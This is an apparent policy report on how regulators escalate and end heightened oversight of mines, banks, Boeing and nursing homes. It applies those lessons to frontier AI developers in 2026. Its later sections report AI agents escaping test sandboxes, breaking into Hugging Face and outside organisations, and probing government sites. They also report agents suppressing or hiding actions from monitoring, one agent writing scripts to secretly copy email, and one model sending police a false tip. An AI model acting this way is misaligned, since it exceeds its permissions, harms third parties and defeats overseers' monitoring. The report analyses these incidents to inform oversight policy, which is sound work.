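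The Brody No. 1 coal mine in West Virginia received a pattern notice in October 2013 after 253 significant and substantial violations in a year. Federal inspectors inspect an entire underground mine four times a year, so the mine averaged about 63 violations per complete inspection, if all of the violations were found in those inspections. If the mine had cut its violations by 95 percent, it would still have averaged about three per inspection. If violations occur independently, its chance of an inspection with no violations would then have been about 4 percent. On the same assumption, a small quarry that averages one violation every two inspections has a 61 percent chance without improving at all.

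Patriot Coal, which had bought Brody at the end of 2012, objected that MSHA was counting violations from before it took over. The complaint is fair if the new owner has changed how the mine works, but restarting the count with each sale would let owners easily avoid the rule by selling. In May 2014, when the notice had been in force for nearly seven months, coal burst from the walls of the mine and killed two miners. Withdrawal orders close the area where an inspector has found a violation, so they can't protect people from a hazard that nobody has cited.

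In September 2010 the Labor Department's inspector general reported that MSHA had never successfully used the power in 32 years. Under rules MSHA adopted in 1990, it counted only violations that had become final, so operators could delay a notice by contesting their citations. MSHA also warned mines of a potential pattern before issuing a notice, and a mine that reduced its violations in the following months avoided the notice.

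Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia coal mine, received one of these warnings in December 2007 and reduced its rate of serious violations enough to avoid further action. The rate then rose again. A computer error kept the mine off the list for another warning in 2009, and in April 2010 an explosion there killed 29 miners.

MSHA issued its first two pattern notices in April 2011. In 2013 it abolished the preliminary warning and changed its rules so that it could count violations that operators were still contesting. Operators argued that they could face withdrawal orders over citations that a judge might later throw out. That can happen, but waiting for every appeal to finish would reward delay, and the NRC also counts findings under appeal.

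### US banks

American bank examiners record most weaknesses in confidential findings called "matters requiring attention". The bank has to correct each one by a deadline. If it doesn't, the supervisor can issue a formal order, which is usually public, and then impose fines or limits on the bank's business.

Silicon Valley Bank shows what can go wrong when escalation is left to discretion. When the bank failed on 10 March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review that April. Examiners had identified several of the weaknesses that caused it to fail, but had been slow to force it to act. In 2024, the GAO reported that the Federal Reserve's procedures for escalating a finding were often unclear, and recommended measurable criteria.

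The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had by then tried to write some down. In May 2023 it added a section on "persistent weaknesses" to its enforcement manual. A bank may have persistent weaknesses if, for example:

- its overall or management rating has been 3 or worse, on a scale where 1 is best and 5 is worst, for more than three years;
- it has failed to carry out all the corrective actions in a formal order in good time; or
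- it has been under several enforcement actions within three years.

The OCC may then restrict the bank's growth, new activities or dividends, or require it to hold more capital. If the bank still doesn't fix its problems, the OCC may require it to shrink, sell businesses or leave a market. These triggers refer directly to unfinished fixes, and the second applies even if nothing else has gone wrong. However, the list is not exhaustive and every step is discretionary, so a bank can predict when it will be at risk of OCC action but not what that action will be.

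The OCC took a similar approach to TD Bank in October 2024, after the bank pleaded guilty to money-laundering offences. It capped the total assets of TD's two US banks at about $434 billion. If the banks miss the deadlines for their corrective actions, the OCC can make them cut their assets by up to 7 percent.

The persistent-weaknesses policy is guidance, which a Comptroller can narrow or withdraw without asking Congress, and regulators have more broadly been moving towards fewer findings. In October 2025 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed a rule that would reserve matters requiring attention for practices that could materially harm a bank's finances and for breaches of banking law. Supporters argued that examiners had been spending their time on documentation and process. The drawback is that a poorly run bank may have fewer recorded weaknesses, so it will take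 longer for any of them to count as persistent.

Wells Fargo is the best-known case of a growth limit. Its employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened millions of accounts that customers may not have authorised. On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve ordered the bank to keep its total assets at or below their end-of-2017 level of about $1.95 trillion. The Fed measured assets as an average over two quarters, so that a large deposit on one day wouldn't put the bank in breach.

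The order set conditions for lifting the cap. Wells Fargo had to write plans to make its board more effective and improve how it managed compliance and operational risks. After the Federal Reserve accepted the plans, the bank had to carry them out and have a third party review the work. The original timetable allowed for that review by the end of September 2018.

The Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo's total assets lasted more than seven years, until 3 June 2025. During that time, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency fined the bank $250 million in September 2021 for falling short on an earlier order, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered it in 2022 to pay $3.7 billion over its treatment of customers. The cap would also have restricted lending during the pandemic, so in April 2020 the Federal Reserve let Wells Fargo exclude emergency small-business loans from the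 total.

The conditions were clearer than most of the exit criteria the NRC has used, though the Federal Reserve still had to decide whether the bank had met them. The order also required a second third-party review, after the cap was lifted, to assess whether the changes were effective and sustainable. This timing is sensible because a bank can't show how its controls cope with growth while it isn't allowed to grow. It also means the Federal Reserve lifted the cap when it accepted that the bank had done the required work, without full evidence that the improvements would last.

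The Federal Reserve has since made closing an ordinary finding easier. In late 2025 it told its examiners to rely on a bank's internal audit department to confirm that the bank has corrected a problem, provided the department is rated satisfactory. This avoids duplicate work, but a firm can in good faith confirm a repair with a test that wouldn't have found the fault, as happened with the smoke tests at Arkansas Nuclear One.

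### Boeing's production limit

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 operating as Alaska Airlines Flight 1282, shortly after it took off from Portland, Oregon. Workers at the factory had removed the panel to repair rivets and had not put back the four bolts that held it in place. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight. It also criticised the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for failing to make sure Boeing dealt with repeated and systemic problems in how it recorded the removal of parts.

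The fix was therefore already unfinished before the accident, but only the accident led the FAA to step up oversight. The FAA had no published rule for when to limit a manufacturer's output. On 24 January it announced that it would not allow Boeing to expand production of the 737 MAX, which in effect capped production at 38 aircraft a month. In a six-week audit that followed, the FAA found that Boeing had failed 33 of 89 checks on parts of its production process.

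The FAA gave Boeing 90 days to write a plan, and Boeing delivered it on 30 May. The two agreed on six measures of how well the factories were working:

- the share of employees who are proficient in their jobs;
- hours spent correcting faulty parts from suppliers and Boeing's own parts factories;
- shortages of parts;
- hours of rework on each aircraft;
- unfinished jobs when an aircraft leaves the final assembly line; and
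- quality faults per aircraft before delivery.

Most of these six measures are good early warnings of problems. Workers who finish a job out of sequence, after the aircraft has moved on, are more likely to forget a step, and something similar had happened with the missing bolts. But Boeing collects the figures itself, and two of the six depend on staff recording faults they could leave unreported. The FAA therefore also needed inspectors in the factories, and it sent more.

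Neither the FAA nor Boeing published the level that each measure had to reach, so outsiders could not tell how close the company was to an increase. On 17 October 2025 the FAA allowed an increase to 42 aircraft a month after its inspectors had reviewed the production lines. Boeing planned to go to 47 and then 52, with at least six months between steps. Raising the limit gradually is a good form of exit because each step tests whether the factory can handle more work, and the regulator can stop if it can't.

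The limit of 38 a month also restricted very little for more than a year. Boeing delivered 265 of its 737s in 2024, an average of 22 a month, partly because it had slowed its lines to improve quality and partly because of a strike that lasted more than seven weeks. It didn't reach 38 a month until around May 2025, so the limit held production back for perhaps five months before the FAA raised it. The limit may still have influenced Boeing earlier, because airlines and investors knew that growth depended on the FAA's approval. A regulator that wants a limit to restrict a firm's production from the first day has to take the firm's actual output into account when setting it.

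### US nursing homes

The Special Focus Facility programme began in 1998 and covers nursing homes that take part in Medicare or Medicaid, the public health insurance schemes. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) scores every home on its recent inspections, giving more points for more serious deficiencies. The homes with the worst scores in each state become candidates, and state officials choose from among them when a place opens.

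The programme has 88 places for roughly 440 candidates, so about four in five of the homes that CMS considers bad enough to qualify get no extra inspections under it. In 2009 the GAO estimated that 580 homes could be counted among the worst in the country, when the programme had room for 136. Budget cuts then shrank the programme. A home's chance of selection therefore depends on how many places its state has as well as on its record.

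A selected home gets a full inspection at least every six months, about twice as often as usual, and its penalties increase if it doesn't improve. If inspectors find that a home has put residents in immediate jeopardy on two visits, CMS may consider ending its public funding. Few nursing homes can survive without that money, and closing one forces frail people to move, so officials are reluctant to end the funding.

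To graduate, a home must pass two full inspections in a row, with no more than 12 deficiencies in each and none graded F or above. CMS grades each deficiency from A to L by how serious it is and how many residents it affects. A bad result from a complaint inspection between the two full inspections also prevents a home from graduating. CMS added the limit of 12 in October 2022 because homes had been graduating with many lesser deficiencies. It also began to monitor graduates for three years, with heavier penalties for those whose performance declines again.

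In 2017 Kaiser Health News examined 528 nursing homes that had graduated from the programme before 2014 and were still open. It found that 52 percent of them had harmed patients or put them in serious jeopardy in the previous three years. In 2025 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services concluded that the programme had not produced lasting improvements.

The 52 percent figure includes any graduate with at least one serious deficiency in three years. Many homes that were never in the programme also have one, so the figure doesn't mean that half the graduates became as bad as before. It does show that passing two inspections is weak evidence about the years that follow.

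### Rules and judgement compared

| Regime | Trigger | Exit | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear sites | Judgement, using published indicators | Judgement, with a yearly check on progress | Sites stay for a decade, and outsiders can't tell what would release them |
| US mines | Numerical screening, then judgement about mitigating circumstances | Rule: one complete inspection without a significant and substantial violation | The regulator rarely uses it, and large mines struggle to leave |
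| US banks | Judgement, guided since 2023 by the OCC's list of persistent weaknesses | Conditions in each order, which the supervisor judges | Supervisors escalate late, and recovery takes years longer than planned |
| Boeing 737 production | Judgement, after an accident | Six measures without published thresholds, then judgement at each step | The regulator acts late, and the cap may not restrict output |
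| US nursing homes | Numerical score, then a state official's choice | Rule: two acceptable inspections in a row | Most candidates never get a place, and many graduates relapse |

None of the five has a fully automatic trigger. Even MSHA and CMS use numbers only to draw up a list, and officials then decide which firms on it to act against. This order is probably right, because the numbers make it harder to overlook a bad firm or pick on an average one, while officials can take other facts into account, such as that a mine has a new owner.

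Exit rules differ more than entry rules. Some are numerical, so a firm can plan for them but may pass by luck. Others rely on the judgement of officials, who can ask whether the changes will last but tend to keep firms in the programme for a long time. Combining the two would avoid the worst problems of each. The firm would have to meet published numbers, and officials who wanted to keep it in the programme after that would have to give written reasons by a fixed date.

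### Do the improvements last?

Most firms look better after a period of heightened oversight. Some of the improvement would have happened anyway because of regression to the mean, though regulators often cite it as proof that the oversight worked. Regulators pick firms at their worst, when they are likely to have been unlucky as well as unsafe, and the bad luck usually doesn't last. In the same way, a plant's findings usually fall after the bad year that led the NRC to open an issue.

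The size of the effect depends on how closely one year's record predicts the next. If the spread of records stays the same from year to year and *r* is the correlation between them, then

expected next record = average + *r* × (this record − average)

Suppose that nursing homes average 8 deficiencies per inspection, that a particular home has 28, and that *r* is 0.5. The home's expected number next time is 8 + 0.5 × 20, or 18. It has 10 fewer deficiencies, a fall of more than a third, even if nobody at the home has changed anything. (The numbers are only illustrative. With a more reliable record, say three years of inspections, *r* would be higher and the fall smaller.)

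The same thing happens in reverse when a firm leaves, because an exit rule picks firms after a run of good results, and some of those runs are lucky. Take a home whose true average is 14 deficiencies, too many to graduate on merit. If its deficiencies follow a Poisson distribution, it will have 12 or fewer, few enough to pass, at about 36 percent of its inspections. Ignoring how serious the deficiencies are, it has a 13 percent chance of passing its first two inspections and about a 43 percent chance of passing two in a row at some point in three years of six-monthly visits. After graduating, it will go back to averaging 14, and its record will look like a recovery followed by a relapse even though its true average never changed.

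The high relapse rate among nursing homes has at least two possible explanations. Homes may improve while inspectors visit often and deteriorate once those frequent visits end, in which case CMS should taper its oversight more slowly. Or many homes may have met the exit rule by chance without improving, in which case CMS should require a longer record before releasing them. Each explanation is probably true of some homes, and we can't distinguish between them by counting relapses.

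The other cases are less useful as statistics but easier to interpret individually. Hartlepool got worse after ONR had picked it out, whereas regression to the mean would predict a better year. This makes it more likely that its problems were real and continuing, although closer attention and a greater willingness to report may explain part of the increase in events. Upper Big Branch's record fits a firm that improved just enough to avoid a penalty, but a temporary improvement through luck would look the same from outside.

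Luck can't explain what happened over 12 years at Aldermaston or seven at Wells Fargo, since good and bad years largely cancel out over such long periods. Both organisations also changed a great deal about how they were managed, but nobody knows how much of that they would have done without the pressure. Wells Fargo had lost two chief executives to the scandal by the spring of 2019 and had its own reasons to reform, and there is no otherwise identical bank without a cap to compare it with.

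In the nursing home programme, hundreds of candidates could serve as a comparison group because their records are about as bad as those of the 88 selected homes, but they don't get the extra inspections. Their records should regress to the mean by a similar amount, so if the selected homes improve by 40 percent and comparable candidates by 30 percent, only the remaining 10 percentage points would be attributable to the programme. The comparison isn't perfect, because state officials may choose the homes they are most worried about. CMS could solve this by drawing lots among candidates with nearly identical scores whenever a place opens, since it can't give them all a place anyway. After a few years, it would know whether special focus makes homes safer and for how long.

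## What authorities can do now about AI developers that leave safety fixes unfinished

No authority rates frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) on a public scale like the NRC's Action Matrix. As of December 2026, there is no published rule for when a developer with unfinished fixes should get more scrutiny. Authorities have other powers, many of them new. The European Union can demand information, test models and fine developers. Some American states have passed laws on frontier AI, while the federal government relies mainly on its consumer protection agency and a voluntary agreement.

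### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the widest powers. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

The European Commission normally begins with a request for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the request must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can then require the developer to meet its legal duties or to reduce a serious risk that the evaluation has confirmed. It can also restrict the model's sale or have the model withdrawn. A developer that ignores a required measure risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or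 €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer can also offer commitments to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make them binding. This resembles the NRC's confirmatory action letter, but the NRC keeps a plant in Column 4 until inspectors have accepted the work, while the Commission can declare that it has no further grounds for action when it accepts the commitments. The Commission could write deadlines and outside checks into its decision, but the Act doesn't require it to. The Act's list of offences includes failing to comply with measures the Commission has required but doesn't mention breaking commitments, so a developer might dispute a fine for breaking one.

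The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August (on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August according to Mondaq). They covered security, outside testing and how developers monitor models already on the market. On 6 November it sent more specific questions to two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, about incidents in which their AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had got out of test environments.

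Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires. But the Commission still didn't know how many there had been or which had happened in Europe, and it had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also said that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Virkkunen described a formal investigation as a possible later step, although some news reports had already called the requests an investigation.

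Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the most serious incident mainly to a research model that only OpenAI staff used. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

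The official's reading makes sense as policy, since a model can harm people outside the company whether or not it is on sale, but it is less secure legally. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but an agent that escapes from a closed test was never supposed to be in those conditions. A court may eventually have to settle the question. Until then, the AI Office can hold OpenAI and Anthropic to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which both have signed and which includes commitments on reporting incidents and taking corrective action.

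### The American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If a developer writes in its framework that it will pause training when a model becomes too dangerous, but then continues training, the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The law is useful for unfinished fixes only if the developer included them in its framework, and the attorney general can't use it to order new fixes.

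The sum, $1 million, is also small. It is 0.005 percent of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year. The EU's maximum fine for the same developer would be $600 million.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. But it defines these incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. An incident that hurts nobody may still count if the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. A developer might therefore not have to report an agent that broke into another company's servers but injured nobody.

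New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a simple form of escalation. Illinois's SB 315 goes further on verification by requiring independent audits from 2028. An auditor can check whether a developer has finished a fix rather than rely on the developer's own report, but the first audits are more than a year away.

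California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers that volunteer, and would give certified developers some protection in court. A certifier could withdraw its certificate from a developer that didn't fix a problem, but a developer with serious problems could choose not to take part.

### The federal government

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that the demands run to more than 50 pages each and cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The agency also plans to make senior executives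 testify under oath.

So far, the FTC has only gathered evidence. It could require specific fixes through a settlement or court order. In its data security cases, settlements commonly last 20 years and require an outside assessor to check the company's work every two years. A company that breaks the terms faces civil penalties. But the FTC's case would have to rest on what a developer told consumers or did to them, and many dangerous failures inside a laboratory may never involve consumers.

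President Trump has preferred what he calls self-policing. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, has an internal team check the monitoring and fix faults, and hires an outside auditor. An independent committee of its board then reviews the audits and enforces the repairs.

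Unlike most of the laws, the board committee addresses unfinished fixes directly. But the government cannot enforce the accord, which the president called "morally binding". A committee of directors also has competing interests if an overdue fix would delay a model that the company is counting on for revenue.

The signatories met officials on 3 December and agreed on some dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the end of December, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to have its board committee meet by then. These dates are for setting up a system, so it isn't yet possible to tell from the accord whether any company finishes its repairs on time.

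A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. It has 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### The powers side by side

The table includes California's general laws on public nuisance and unfair competition, which the state is now using against OpenAI.

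| Instrument | Can it require a fix? | Who can verify the fix? | What if the developer doesn't do it? | Terms for release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, through required measures or binding commitments | The AI Office or experts it appoints | Fines; limits on the model or its withdrawal | Possible, but the Act doesn't require any |
| California SB 53 | Only what the developer put in its own framework | Nobody by inspection; the state gets reports | Up to $1 million per violation | None |
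| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much as in California | Nobody by inspection; the state gets reports | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | The audits can reveal a need for one | Independent auditors, from 2028 | The audit itself carries no sanction | None |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Yes, as a condition of a voluntary certificate | A private certifier | Loss of the certificate | The certifier's own |
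| FTC | Yes, after a settlement or court order | An outside assessor, if the order includes one | Civil penalties | Usually a fixed end date |
| California's general laws | Yes, if a judge orders it | Whoever the judge appoints | Contempt of court | The judge's |
| White House accord | The company's own board committee can | An auditor the company hires | No government sanction | None |

Only the EU can require a fix, check it and punish a developer for not making it, all without first going to court, and even the EU has no standard terms for ending its scrutiny. The last column is mostly empty because these laws don't put developers under heightened oversight. They let an authority act on a violation, and once the developer has paid a penalty or settled, the authority may have no reason to check whether the fix lasted.

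### Where AI staff can report concerns

An authority that can't inspect a developer depends heavily on what employees tell it. SB 53 protects staff who report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the person who made the report every month and brief their directors every quarter, which makes it harder for a middle manager to hide a complaint.

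SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An employee in another department who notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also does not cover testers employed by outside firms.

In Europe, the AI Office has run an online tool for confidential reports since November 2025. Since August 2026, EU law has also protected whistleblowers who report breaches of the AI Act. American staff can go to the Securities and Exchange Commission if they believe their company has misled investors. This channel will matter more if OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public, as many expect.

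The NRC publishes monthly allegation counts for each nuclear site, but outsiders have nothing similar for AI developers. California's attorney general will begin publishing an anonymised yearly summary of reports in 2027. If the summary isn't broken down by company, outsiders won't be able to spot a surge at one developer the way the NRC spotted one at Saint Lucie.

### OpenAI's incidents and pauses

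Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, in a supposedly isolated environment and with some safeguards reduced. The agents got onto the internet and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* reports that OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended.

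OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and promised a technical report. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of the incident, and asked METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks, to assess the models' behaviour. OpenAI published the promised report in August.

On 7 August OpenAI also announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the problem.

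On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until the company could "establish more evidence of alignment" (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*), meaning evidence that the model does what its developers intend. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused development for safety reasons, though the company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face.

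The large run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that new safety and security requirements were in place by then. OpenAI itself wrote those requirements and judged that it had met them.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that on 16 September the company disclosed six more incidents and announced a new process for reporting safety problems internally. Four days later, and about three weeks after the large run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* instead links the pause to agents that had probed government websites.

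This second pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found several ways out, including through previously unknown software flaws. The company fixed the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October. It announced the restart on 23 October.

OpenAI concluded that its agents had found no way to get online that was both trivially easy to use and hidden from its monitoring, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. This fairly narrow claim leaves room for routes that are difficult to use and for easy ones that the monitoring would detect. Easy but detectable routes are acceptable only if someone responds to the alarm fast enough.

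On 22 October METR and Redwood Research disclosed that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since repaired everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI may well have done the work, but it is like a nuclear plant that has closed a corrective action before any inspector has checked it, and no inspection of OpenAI is scheduled.

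On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that a few weeks earlier one of its agents had written scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to someone with no right to see it. The agent never ran them, and OpenAI was unsure why it had written them. This was a different kind of failure from an escape, so it isn't evidence that the September repairs failed.

### Anthropic's incidents and halts

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company published a 186-page report in mid-August arguing that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards. The argument may be sound, but it depends on Anthropic following those safeguards, and no authority was able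 to check whether it did.

Anthropic did stop some narrower work. It announced on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. No authority ordered these halts, so Anthropic also decided when to end them.

More incidents came to light in October. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, Anthropic's models had tried to get into government websites, and one had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The attempts on government sites resemble the earlier break-ins. Their timing is very important, but the press accounts do not give dates, so it is unclear whether they happened before or after the company changed its testing.

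### Who decided that it was safe to restart

| Halt | Condition for restarting | Who set it | Who checked it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two-week training pause disclosed 18 August | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring | OpenAI | OpenAI | A model got onto the internet on 20 September |
| OpenAI, largest training run, held until 28 August | New safety and security requirements; more evidence of alignment | OpenAI | OpenAI | The same incident |
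| OpenAI, most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | Repairs after its own agents tried to break out | OpenAI | OpenAI | A different kind of failure, disclosed 18 November |
| Anthropic, some tests and training, announced 31 August | No published condition | Anthropic | No outside check announced | More incidents reported in October, without dates |

In both July and September, an OpenAI model reached the internet from an environment that should have kept it offline. The September incident came within weeks of OpenAI's August work to strengthen its environments, and the company's own agents then found further ways out, so that work was evidently incomplete. OpenAI may still have kept its promise to strengthen the environments, since it may have made every improvement it planned. The company has not said whether the August work covered the faulty setting, and the September model may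 not have come from the run that OpenAI restarted in August.

An NRC-style regulator would also ask how long the environments must go without an escape before anyone can rely on them. The two escapes were about 71 days apart. If escapes happened at random at that rate and nothing had changed, there would still be a 41 percent chance of none in the first nine weeks after the October restart. That chance would fall to 5 percent after about seven months, in early May 2027. This estimate is very rough because it uses a single interval to estimate the rate, and OpenAI has had other incidents. If the true rate is higher, the wait would be shorter. The 11-day pause was long enough to find and repair faults, but far too short to show that the repairs had worked.

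OpenAI could reasonably reply that it can't leave its most capable models idle for seven months after every incident, and that attacking its own systems produces evidence much faster than waiting. The second point is a good one, because deliberate tests are the best substitute for waiting when failures are rare, and they revealed real faults here. But such tests are more convincing when the people who run them don't also decide whether training can resume.

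### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges that the company created a public nuisance by failing to secure and monitor its tests, and misled the public about its safeguards. He also alleges that, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping. Bonta blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety and called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

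OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general's office.

Virkkunen gave some support to OpenAI's first point in October, when she told the EU's scientific advisers that Google DeepMind, Meta and some independent testing organisations had also had incidents. But a problem that is common in an industry can still result from carelessness. OpenAI's openness also makes comparisons harder, because a developer that looks for incidents and publishes them will seem worse than one that does neither. The figure of 80 is a poor measure of safety unless we know how serious the incidents were and how many had the same cause. OpenAI has separately told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised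 activity by its agents, but this is a count of organisations and can't be compared directly with the 80 incidents.

The allegation about ignored warnings is more serious, but the court has not yet tested it. If OpenAI's staff knew in the spring that agents were getting out and the company didn't act, it had left a known problem unfixed before July. Bonta also notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

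California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. The remedies it seeks include better monitoring, secure testing and penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). Such an order could fill several gaps in the table of powers, since a judge can set deadlines, appoint someone to check the work and decide when the order ends. But the case could take years, and the models OpenAI was testing in July will be long out of date by then.

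On the day Bonta sued, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, to examine its models and safeguards. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. Altman said he would match Anthropic's offer to give evaluators the same access as employees, while the agreements give each assessor the access its study needs. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so it could still meet the pledge, but Altman gave no authority the power to enforce it.

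Outsiders still can't see much of the evidence they need to judge either company. The AI Office has not published its questions or the answers, and developers' incident reports to the EU and California are confidential. OpenAI has described the conditions for its restarts only in general terms and has not said what result would have kept training on hold.

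## How entry and exit rules could work for AI developers

Researchers and AI companies have proposed several ways to oversee frontier developers. Most proposals cover which companies an authority should oversee and what it should be able to see. Few address when it should step up oversight of a particular developer, or what that developer would have to do to return to normal oversight.

### Escalation and exit in the existing proposals

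In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Wills proposes that governments supervise AI companies much as they supervise banks. Officials could read a developer's internal documents, sit in on its meetings and interview its staff, and would have discretion over how to act on what they learned. A law would bar any company that did not submit to supervision from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Officials would start with informal guidance. If that didn't work, they could require changes, delay a release or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

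These steps resemble Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, but Wills doesn't tie them to particular triggers. He thinks AI changes too fast for rigid rules, and accepts that without them companies may not always know how to comply. The post has no test for stepping down either, although Wills expects companies that are open with their supervisors to get lighter oversight.

Some supporters of this idea want "dedicated continuous supervision", modelled on how the largest American banks are supervised. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight biggest bank groups, and those teams read daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. Supporters argue that AI developers need similar supervision because they may run their most dangerous models internally months before release, when a periodic inspection would miss them. A permanent team would also notice if a developer quietly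 abandoned a promised fix. But close supervision doesn't settle when regulators should escalate. Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank found several of the weaknesses that led to its failure, but didn't force it to act in time.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) say a law should cover companies that spend more than a set amount a year on AI research or computing. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would instead have applied to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider training compute a poor guide to danger, because developers have found other ways to make models more capable. In the month of the veto, for example, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at maths and coding and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

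They deliberately leave open what the law should require of those companies. Still, their approach suits unfinished fixes, because many fixes involve company systems that outlast any one model, such as those that isolate test environments. If the rules applied to individual models, a developer could retire a model and argue that the promised fix no longer mattered.

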